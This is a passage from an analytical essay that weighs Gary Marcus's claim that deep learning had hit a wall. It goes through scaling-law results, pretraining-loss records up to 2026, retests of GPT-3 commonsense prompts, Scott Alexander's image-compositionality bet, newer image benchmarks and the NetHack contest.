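The first number is the lowest possible loss, since even an ideal reader could not predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by its finite training data. For Gopher, the second is about 0.05 and the third about 0.25, so making Gopher infinitely large and training it on the same text would have lowered its loss by only 0.05. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size added 0.03 to its loss, but its extra text reduced the loss by 0.09. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the equation in 2024, and their constants roughly halve Gopher's data term but still leave it well above the term for size.

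The table gives each model's score on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing earns 25 percent.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 43.9% |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 67.5% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 69.3% |

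Chinchilla beat Gopher and came close to PaLM, a model almost eight times its size. On TruthfulQA, with no worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 43.6 percent and Gopher 29.5 percent. Training on more text therefore made a model more truthful even without fine-tuning. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four of the 57 MMLU subjects, though two were college mathematics and formal logic.

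If Gopher was trained on too little data, its disappointing results are weaker evidence of a limit to scaling than Marcus could have known when he wrote, though they are still evidence against relying on size alone. Chinchilla also supports his remark that the scaling laws are observations and not laws of nature, since one of them needed correcting within three weeks of his essay. But the correction meant that companies could get more from the computing power they had, which is the opposite of what he was warning about.

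Google announced PaLM less than four weeks after the essay. Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues trained three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and tested them on about 150 tasks from the BIG-bench collection. On roughly a quarter of the tasks, performance improved much more between 62 and 540 billion parameters than expected from the improvement between 8 and 62 billion. In a test of matching English proverbs to their meanings, for example, the middle model scored 25 percent and the largest 87 percent. On some other tasks, such as working out whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, the largest model was hardly better than the middle one.

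Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such jumps. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many came from scoring answers only as right or wrong, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Even if they are right, the largest PaLM model could do things that the middle-sized one could not, and nobody could have predicted from the loss what those things would be.

PaLM's results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, separate the effect of model size from the effect of method. The largest model solved 17 percent of the problems when it had to answer immediately. It solved 54 percent, 37 points more, when the examples in the prompt showed the working, which led it to write out its own steps first. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, and it is an early use of test-time compute. With the same kind of prompt, the middle-sized model solved 33 percent,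 21 points fewer than the largest. A calculator raised the largest model's score by another 4 points, to 58 percent.

By early April 2022, the reasoning results that Marcus had cited were out of date. Larger models were improving on mathematical word problems, where Gopher's results had been discouraging, and they improved most when researchers also used them in a new way.

### Pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 to late 2026

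Companies published much less about the size and training of their models after 2022. One exception was OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before training ended, the company had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. So a scaling law held for at least one large step beyond the models Marcus knew about. The report did not disclose the model's size or data, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

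On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a longer record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the loss of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. He proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards among AI developers. All 13 are base models, which have been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained further. Their losses were measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

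In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the first rate, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rises by about 2 percent of its value each year, and at the second by about 17 percent. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model, whose loss is even lower according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

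The factor of seven is uncertain. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR's estimates range from about four to about ten depending on how one fits the lines. The steep part of the curve covers less than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it acknowledges that the set of code is small.

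Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would give them an advantage on a test made of code. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Their losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, and his main result was about the same whichever kind of text he used. The bias Ord described is therefore probably small, unless OpenAI's models differ from these in that respect.

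The slow years before the break are the best available evidence for Marcus's view. Mowshowitz points out that loss, the quantity that the scaling laws describe, differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. For most of that time, loss hardly improved at the best-known AI company, which is consistent with press reports in late 2024 of slowing returns from larger models.

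But a flat curve shows that scaling had stopped working only if OpenAI was scaling up at the time. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum writer gw thinks it was not. According to gw, people who follow the industry know that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then finished a model around March 2026 that Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw therefore attributes the steep fall since then mostly to OpenAI catching up, but offers this as the default hypothesis and does not claim to have proved it.

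Two other facts fit this account. GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models before and after it, had a lower loss than they did, as a scaling law would predict. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, 2026. Its models' loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had stayed nearly flat, and a limit inherent in deep learning should have slowed both companies. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a speed-up in Anthropic's figures, but a less clear one, and warns that the two companies measured loss on different data.

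Whatever caused the flat years, the record contradicts the claim that progress has slowed. Even on METR's lowest estimate, OpenAI's loss was falling several times faster at the end of 2026 than in the years after Marcus wrote. Raschka takes the record as confirmation that pretraining is "not plateauing". Under a power law, a company that multiplies its computing power by the same factor each year should see slightly smaller drops in loss over time, so a speed-up this large requires either much faster growth in computing power or better methods.

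The figures do not show whether OpenAI's models have stayed on one scaling curve, fallen short of it, or moved to a better curve because of new methods. Only a version of the chart with computing power instead of dates on the horizontal axis could show that, and Raschka would like to see one.

### Pure scaling and new methods

Pure scaling means scaling up a model without changing the method. The models in the Kaplan and Gopher studies came close to this. Fine-tuning, chain-of-thought prompting and tools are new methods, although companies can scale them up too. A chart of loss by date combines the effects of scaling and new methods, so even a very steep drop cannot show that size alone is enough.

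Pretraining loss also does not measure any improvement from later stages of training. The most important of these stages is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. Companies have used it since 2024 to make reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

Those gains could be large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI models from before and after this change, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of this 22-point difference to reinforcement learning. By comparison, OpenAI's best model rose by only 8 points between April and December 2025 on the research organization Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

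Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, drew the same distinction when he published the company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he also wrote, as Techkoll reports, that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved capability with almost no change in loss, so loss misses much of what makes models capable. This partly concedes Marcus's first objection, that the measure in the scaling laws was not the one that mattered. Marcus, however, feared that prediction would improve without understanding, whereas o3's capability rose with no change in prediction.

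The 2026 figures are closer to what he feared. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in February, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching change in trend. In a note they call tentative, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. OpenAI's models may have improved first by using long answers better and later through better pretraining, which could have kept the combined score rising steadily.

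Ivanov has made the best attempt so far to measure how much of models' improvement came from lower pretraining loss and how much came from other sources. He studied 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that gain, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent, came from something other than lower pretraining loss.

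The other half of the gain, which came from lower loss, is not all due to size either, because better data and better pretraining methods also lower the loss. Ivanov is also unsure whether his result holds for companies that keep their weights private. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models improved only because they grew, or with the view that pretraining had stopped mattering.

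The contribution of test-time compute, the computing power a model uses on each answer, is the hardest to isolate. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared, but within the same few months companies used more reinforcement learning, increased test-time compute and trained models to write out their reasoning. One of Epoch's four measures, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting.

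Comparing releases from different companies helps a little to explain when improvement sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. He asks whether each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, the cause was a new method that the two companies adopted at different times.

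o3-pro is a version of o3 that OpenAI set to think for longer. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147.1 and o3-pro 147.5, a difference well within the margin of error. The extra thinking time evidently added little on this index for a model that already reasoned at length. PaLM had gained 37 points on its word problems just from writing out its working, so test-time compute may bring most of its benefit early on, or only after training has taught a model to use it.

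All these methods are still deep learning in the ordinary sense. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters of the same kind of neural network, and a chain of reasoning is text that the network produces. The measurements therefore support Marcus against anyone who thought that larger models would be enough, but they count against the title of his essay. Nobody has tested pure scaling directly by training a model with the methods of 2020 and the computing power of 2026. The companies that could afford to do this have preferred to spend the money on other things.

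## Prompts that models failed, and what happened when they were tried again

Marcus also relied on questions that most people find easy but GPT-3 got wrong, a simpler kind of evidence than the scaling studies. His best-known example in Nautilus was a prompt about a glass of cranberry and grape juice, which GPT-3 treated as a fatal poison. Anyone with access to a newer model could try the same prompts on it. Several people did, and they soon disagreed about what the results meant.

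### How Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3

The juice prompt came from tests that Marcus and Ernest Davis designed in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 runs, which covered about 80 different prompts. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts at two settings, one where GPT-3 always gave the continuation it rated most probable and one where it chose words partly at random. Marcus and Davis graded 71 of the answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

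Marcus and Davis also tried the drink story with other liquids. When the teaspoon held bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, GPT-3's most probable continuation put the drinker in the hospital, which they counted as a success, but when it held grape juice, the drinker died. The continuations may have depended mostly on the story's structure, in which a thirsty person with a blocked nose drinks something odd, and little on what the drink was. That fits Marcus's view of the model as a pattern matcher. At the second setting, the drinker survived the grape juice but got an alarmed look from a brother, and Marcus and Davis counted that answer as a failure too.

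The tally is not an error rate, because Marcus and Davis made the prompts difficult on purpose and screened them beforehand. They tested them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly, without recording how many there were. They called their own totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the collection to measure progress. Marcus mentioned none of this in the 2022 essay, nor did he mention that GPT-3 had got about as many of the prompts right as wrong.

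### Alexander's retest and the full rerun

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2 and found that it muddled his instructions. He predicted that a few months of research would fix most of the problems, which some readers thought naive. In his June 2022 post *My Bet*, he defended the prediction by giving Marcus's old prompts to the newest version of GPT-3.

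Nine of the prompts came from Marcus's January 2020 article about GPT-2, which had failed all nine. The newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. It correctly added one trophy to two, and it warned that drinking a bottle of hydrochloric acid would probably be fatal. It still lost track of a set of keys left in a pub. Alexander also tried a similar question for each prompt, to check that OpenAI had not just added Marcus's examples by hand.

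The newer version scored 4.5 out of 6 on six more prompts that the first GPT-3 had failed in the 2020 tests. The thirsty person now took a cautious sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the taste. The half mark was for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers who goes to court in a bathing suit. GPT-3's answer described this as improper but suggested that the judge might be lenient. It failed a story about a present for Jack, who already has a top, by writing that he would "like a bottom".

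Some of the wrong answers depended on the wording. GPT-3 chose Spanish to complete a statement by someone who grew up in Trenton and speaks a language fluently. Alexander thought this was a fair guess, since Americans seldom mention that they are fluent in English. When he asked what such a person's first language would most likely be, GPT-3 answered English. The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* describes an earlier retest of Marcus's GPT-2 examples, with a prompt that first introduced Stephen Hawking as a man who answers questions clearly and correctly. GPT-3 handled all of them well. A text predictor continues in the manner of the text it receives, so a model that answers incorrectly under one wording may still be able to answer correctly under another.

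Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds easy tasks that it fails, a bigger model does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. He wrote that each deficiency Marcus lists "gets corrected within a year or two", which overstates his own results, since he had marked only 9.5 to 11.5 of the 15 prompts as correct. He did not claim to have refuted Marcus, and wrote that someone could fix the flaws of ELIZA, a primitive chatbot, one at a time and it would still have nothing like human intelligence.

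Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could find improvements but not any prompts that the new version had started getting wrong. If a model answers every question correctly half the time, at random, about half of its failures will come out right on a retest even though the model has not changed. The 2020 list suggests that something like this happened. Of the four prompts that Alexander counted as clearly fixed, the first GPT-3 had already got two right at one of its two settings (the ones about a table too wide for a doorway and a glass of lemonade stirred with a cigarette).

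In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran all 80 prompts through the newer version of the model. It succeeded on 50 percent, up from 45 percent in 2020, and failed 40 percent, down from 45 percent. Some answers had got worse. For example, on the old puzzle about frogs on a log, the first GPT-3 had correctly answered seven, but the newer one answered five. Davis and Marcus granted that the new answers were less bizarre and that the errors tended to be subtler.

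Their rerun is a better test than Alexander's, but its result is also weak evidence about how much GPT-3 had improved. A change of five points on 80 prompts could easily be chance. Their marking was also strict. They failed an answer about eating soup without a spoon because it proposed asking the waiter for a spoon or, if there were none, a fork or a straw. They marked as flawed the new reply to the grape-juice prompt, that the mixture would not taste great but would probably be fine. With marking this strict, a model's answers could become much less absurd without its success rate rising. Neither side graded the answers blind, and both had already taken a public position.

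### Specific prompts and general weaknesses

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw "zero qualitative change". He judged models by whether they still made the same general types of error, for instance in physical reasoning or in keeping track of objects, not by whether they now passed the "specific strings" he and Davis had typed. He argued that the newer models had seen more text, perhaps including his published examples. As evidence, he offered a new failure. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt had recently become popular because it improved GPT-3's scores, but Davis got a wrong answer with it on his first try. He asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 concluded that it would take nine months.

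Marcus also admitted that he and Davis could develop only "a pretty good hunch" from about 150 borrowed runs of GPT-3 and 14 of DALL-E 2, which Scott Aaronson had shared with them. He then offered Alexander a bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it was basically the same design with more data, they would find lots of reasoning failures within a day.

The distinction between a prompt and a type of error is sound, since a model can learn the answer to one prompt without learning anything general. But Marcus's types were so broad that almost any mistake would count as proof that they persisted. He allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring mistakes per attempt, without saying how few would mean the problem had gone. Alexander declined the bet because he, too, expected GPT-4 to make mistakes.

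In his second post on Astral Codex Ten, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander considered what such mistakes imply about future models. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. He used a figure of 100 trillion for the human brain, which he called irresponsible. By that figure, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned poorly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He could not see how this showed that a brain-sized model would fail.

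He also doubted that silly errors show that a model lacks an ability. He asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT-3, and the child got 73 percent right, while GPT-3 got 63 percent. He cited interviews in which the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told Uzbek peasants that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. When Luria asked what color the bears there were, one man replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about things he had not seen. Scott Alexander suspected that logical reasoning grows out of pattern matching as brains get larger and people practice it, though he put the odds near 50-50. His comparison with the child weakens the argument that a silly answer shows the lack of any model of the world, because few people would say that five-year-olds have no such model. It does not show that the child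 and GPT-3 went wrong for the same reasons.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had never claimed proof. He argued that companies had given scaling an expensive trial, and that the remaining failures were "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider alternatives. He also used "wall" in a narrower sense than in the title of his essay. The BIG-bench paper, which had just appeared, reported progress with scale on some measures but not on others, and Marcus wrote, "The stuff that isn't scaling is the 'wall'". In that sense, even a single task can be a wall until a later model succeeds at it.

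Unlike the essay, this exchange produced numbers. Alexander listed five predictions with probabilities, and Marcus answered them.

| Alexander's prediction | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a deep learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Agreed |
| By 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | "Deep learning based" is too vague |
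| The first AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" is too vague |
| It will do so without a shift to deliberately added neurosymbolic systems | 66% | 20% |
| It will need no paradigm shift of any kind | 40% | 10% |

The first prediction came true in 2023, when GPT-4 appeared and Marcus judged it a huge advance. He accepted bets on the last two, but nobody can settle them until most people agree that some system is AGI. Aaronson had asked him to name something that GPT-10 would still do badly if it contained no new ideas. Marcus answered that if a model just like GPT-3, only bigger, could watch whole movies, explain the characters' motives and tell people when to laugh, he would post a video admitting that he was wrong. This clear commitment covers only a model "with no extra bells and whistles", and no leading company has continued to rely on scale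 alone.

Later that month Steven Pinker, Marcus's former doctoral supervisor, defended the prompts on different grounds in an essay that Aaronson (2022) published with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker separated two questions, whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does and whether making such models larger is the way to build better AI. He thought Marcus and Davis were testing a hypothesis about the first. He argued that scientists do not commit to one decisive test in advance but design more sensitive tests as they learn more, so finding new blunders in each new model is ordinary research and not moving the goalposts. As further evidence that people do not think and speak the way GPT-3 does, he noted that it needed half a trillion words of training text, roughly 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children talk fairly well after three years.

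This is a good defense of the prompts as psychology, but it gives little support to the essay, whose title makes a claim about engineering. Pinker himself pointed out that airplanes outdo birds without flying as birds do. A network that learns language differently from humans may still keep improving. Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making such blunders. He added that even if they did, this would not show that they were approaching AGI, because he considered "general intelligence" a meaningless idea.

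Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI, replied that the two camps agreed on most of the facts. Both thought that GPT-3 was astonishing and that it only predicted text, but they differed in which point they emphasized. He disputed Pinker's point about general intelligence, arguing that a simulation of Einstein that thought a thousand times faster would clearly count as superintelligent, so whether anyone could build something like it was a question for engineers. Pinker answered that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms for particular ends, and that even a sped-up Einstein would have to wait for the results of experiments. Aaronson was also struck that Marcus's and Alexander's probabilities were much closer together than their rhetoric. This fits their estimates that some new paradigm is needed (90 percent for Marcus, 60 for Alexander) better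 than their estimates that symbols are needed (80 and 34).

### The bet with Vitor

Vitor, one of the commenters who had called Alexander naive, was willing to bet money on their disagreement. It was about compositionality, which means getting the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they are arranged. DALL-E 2 usually drew everything a prompt mentioned but arranged it in whatever way was most common. If a prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut might wear the lipstick instead. Vitor thought a real solution would require an internal model of the world and be about as hard as building human-level AI.

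In June 2022 they bet $100 on five pictures:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral

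On June 1, 2025, they would give the prompts to the best image generator available, ten tries each. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. The ten tries made the test easier than it sounds, because a system that drew a given scene correctly only one time in ten would still have about a 65 percent chance of passing that prompt. The bet therefore tested whether a model could sometimes get such a picture right, much more than whether it could do so reliably.

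In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory, reporting that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. Google had announced Imagen in May, so a winning system had probably existed before the bet began.

Many of Alexander's readers disagreed with his marking, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI systems, had ten of its raters look at the pictures. Only the picture of the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly over whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. The company also asked raters to describe the pictures without seeing the prompts, which was a useful check because people are more likely to see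 something in a picture if they know it is meant to be there. Nobody mentioned a factory, a cathedral or a fox with lipstick. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited to try again.

In January 2024, Chen's team at Surge AI judged pictures from two newer systems, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. They found that DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine of ten tries and the farmer in two, but never the llama, the raven or the astronaut. None of Midjourney's 50 pictures passed. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), a question with 85 forecasters, the community prediction had been 90 percent for yes.

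Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* has the whole series of pictures, up to the ones GPT-4o made on the day the bet ended. GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

| Date | System | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
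| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI | 0 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed that this was bad behavior and apologized.

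Alexander was right about the three years, though not about the "few months" he had first predicted. The result does not show that size alone was enough. In 2022 he had imagined a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", whereas OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o's language model itself. GPT-4o was still a deep learning system, however, and it succeeded before human-level AI existed.

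### The "victory lap" and its critics

Alexander's post began by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but denied that anyone had mastered compositionality. He wrote that he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it "stupid". The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them or on pictures like them.

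Marcus then gave GPT-4o a prompt of his own, for five figures lined up on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus also reported a success, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and he called GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2. He predicted that people would still find such failures easily in late 2027, and he attributed this to "limitations inherent in LLMs" (large language models).

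Alexander replied that GPT-4o did just as well on other prompts of about the same difficulty, which it could not have memorized. A reader of Astral Codex Ten had tried Marcus's old examples with the details changed. ChatGPT correctly drew a purple sphere on a red block on a blue cube with a white cylinder nearby, and a horse riding a cowboy. It made many errors when asked for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20. The reader thought the model understood the request but tended to draw every watch at ten past ten. These few trials make memorization an unlikely explanation for GPT-4o's success with simple arrangements, which Marcus had said DALL-E 2 could not draw reliably.

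GPT-4o still made mistakes with more complicated arrangements, as Alexander had shown before Marcus replied. He had asked it for a picture of a fox with lipstick, a red basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven holding a key, and it did not get everything right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He expected the problem to go away when models could draw a picture in stages and check each stage against the prompt.

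Both men were now describing the same behavior. GPT-4o drew short prompts well and long ones badly, and each man could cite the results that supported his view. To measure how quickly performance fell as prompts grew longer, someone had to write many new prompts and count how many the model drew correctly.

### Tests with new prompts

In *GenEval 2* (December 2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues re-examined GenEval, a widely used test with 553 simple prompts about objects, colors, numbers and positions. Human raters judged that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, now drew 96.7 percent of them correctly. GenEval's automatic scoring had understated the model's accuracy by marking many good pictures as wrong.

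They then wrote 800 new prompts by combining words at random, so that few of the scenes could have appeared in training data. Each prompt has between three and ten parts, where a part is an object, a number, an attribute such as a color, or a relation such as "behind". One ten-part prompt is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Human raters checked every part of each picture. The best model, Qwen-Image, got 85.3 percent of the parts right, but it got every part right in only 35.8 percent of the prompts. GPT-4o was not among the eight image generators tested.

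Errors on individual parts can account for most of the gap between those two figures, without any additional failure to combine the parts. If a model gets each part right 85.3 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a three-part prompt 62 percent of the time and a ten-part prompt 20 percent of the time. The average over all eight lengths is 38 percent, close to what Qwen-Image scored.

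Two other results support Marcus more directly. Qwen-Image drew 99 percent of the objects correctly but only 60 percent of their relative positions, and compositionality is about arrangement. The four newest models also averaged close to zero on the most complex prompts, lower than would be expected if their errors were independent.

Image generators improved further in 2026. In April the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as a hard case in 2022. One picture doesn't show how often the system would succeed, though, and a harder test from October suggests that failures remained common. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests image models on text, physical consistency, unusual instructions and other skills. Under its strict scoring, Google's Nano Banana Pro got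 23.9 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 got 14.9.

GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0 when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first. The image generator was unchanged, so many of its failures must have come from working out what the picture should contain, not from drawing it. This is close to Alexander's guess that planning would help. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for rewriting prompts, brought almost no improvement, so the benefit depended on which model did the rewriting.

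Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. With a year left, that looks likely to come true for pictures. His explanation, that the limits are inherent in language models, fits poorly with a test on which a better language model more than doubled the score.

### Unreliability now and limits later

One bad answer is enough to refute a claim that a system is always right. The grape-juice story showed that GPT-3 could be badly wrong about an ordinary drink, and nobody should have let it give medical advice unsupervised in 2022. The successes of later models don't change that, because users in 2022 didn't have those models. But to measure how often a model fails, testers have to choose prompts without first checking whether it fails them, as in GenEval 2.

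No number of failures by existing models can show that deep learning has a permanent limit, because that claim also covers models nobody has built yet. Showing such a limit requires an argument for why the method itself cannot produce the right answer. Marcus had such an argument, about symbols, and the prompts were supposed to illustrate it. Alexander's retests could not refute that argument either, since a method with a real limit might still pass every easy test before reaching it.

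New prompts can provide some evidence if testers fix the type of problem in advance and compare older and newer models on it. If a limit is lasting, scores should stay low while the models improve in other ways. On GenEval 2, without any rewriting of the prompts, the share drawn correctly rose from 2.5 percent for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) to 31 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025).

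## The argument that AI needs symbols, and the NetHack contest

Marcus expected deep learning to have a lasting limit because he thought AI needs symbols, an argument that takes up much of the second half of his essay. His main experimental support was a 2021 contest in which programs played NetHack, a computer game from 1987.

### Why rules should carry over to new cases

In the Nautilus essay, a symbol is a code, meaning a pattern that stands for something. In the ASCII code for text, the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A. To a driver, a red octagon marked "STOP" means stop. Marcus distinguished between having such codes and processing them the way algebra does, and he blamed much of the confusion in the field on people who missed the difference. Neural networks may well have codes. They turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and Marcus thought embeddings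 looked "remarkably like symbols", but he found the algebra-like processing missing.

Algebraic processing needs variables, operations and bindings. In the essay's example, x = y + 2, the variables are x and y, the operation is addition, and a binding sets y to 12 for one calculation. The operation doesn't depend on which value is bound to the variable. Likewise, a word processor's copy command works on any passage in any document, including documents written after the command was programmed.

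Marcus expected rules to handle the unusual cases on which trained networks failed. The networks in his 1997 experiment were trained only on examples whose last digit was 0, and they had no variable for "whatever digit is in this position".

The argument doesn't explain how a system gets from the world to the symbols. A rule about stop signs helps a car only after something has recognized the sign, perhaps with a person standing half behind it. Marcus accepted this, which is why he wanted networks as well as rules. He gives less attention in the essay to a second difficulty, which is that a rule applies to every new case, including those where it is wrong.

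Marcus's four reasons for hybrids, from the use of written knowledge to the opacity of neural networks, mostly follow from the same account. He cited a 2022 study by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues, who found that language models calculated more accurately with numbers that had appeared more often in their training text. The accuracy of a machine that applied a rule for multiplication would not depend on how common a number was, so this was good evidence that the models of the time were not applying one.

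### The contest

NetHack is a single-player game drawn in text characters. The player has to descend through about 50 levels of a dungeon, find the Amulet of Yendor and get out with it, which players call ascending. The game builds a new dungeon for each game, and a character who dies stays dead. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to the organizers' report on the contest, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022).

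The organizers, led by researchers at Facebook and the competition platform AIcrowd, let teams either train a neural network or write a program by hand. The contest drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions in 144 days. Each program could press any of 113 keys and had to play all kinds of characters, from sturdy Valkyries to feeble Tourists. In the final round, the organizers ran each submission on 4,096 games. They ranked programs by the number of games won, then by median score and then by mean score. No program won a game, so the median decided the contest.

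Symbolic programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. Marcus's phrase "a score of 3 to 1" refers to that ratio.

AutoAscend recorded every level it had visited, the monsters in view and the contents of its bag. It chose among "strategies", each a piece of code for one kind of behavior, and a more urgent strategy could interrupt a less urgent one. For example, it stopped exploring to fight when a monster appeared, and stopped fighting when it needed emergency healing. In a fight, it scored 34 possible actions and took the one with the highest score. It ate fresh, safe corpses until it was full, and if there were none, it ate rations when hungry. If it was fainting, it prayed, unless it had already prayed in the last 500 turns.

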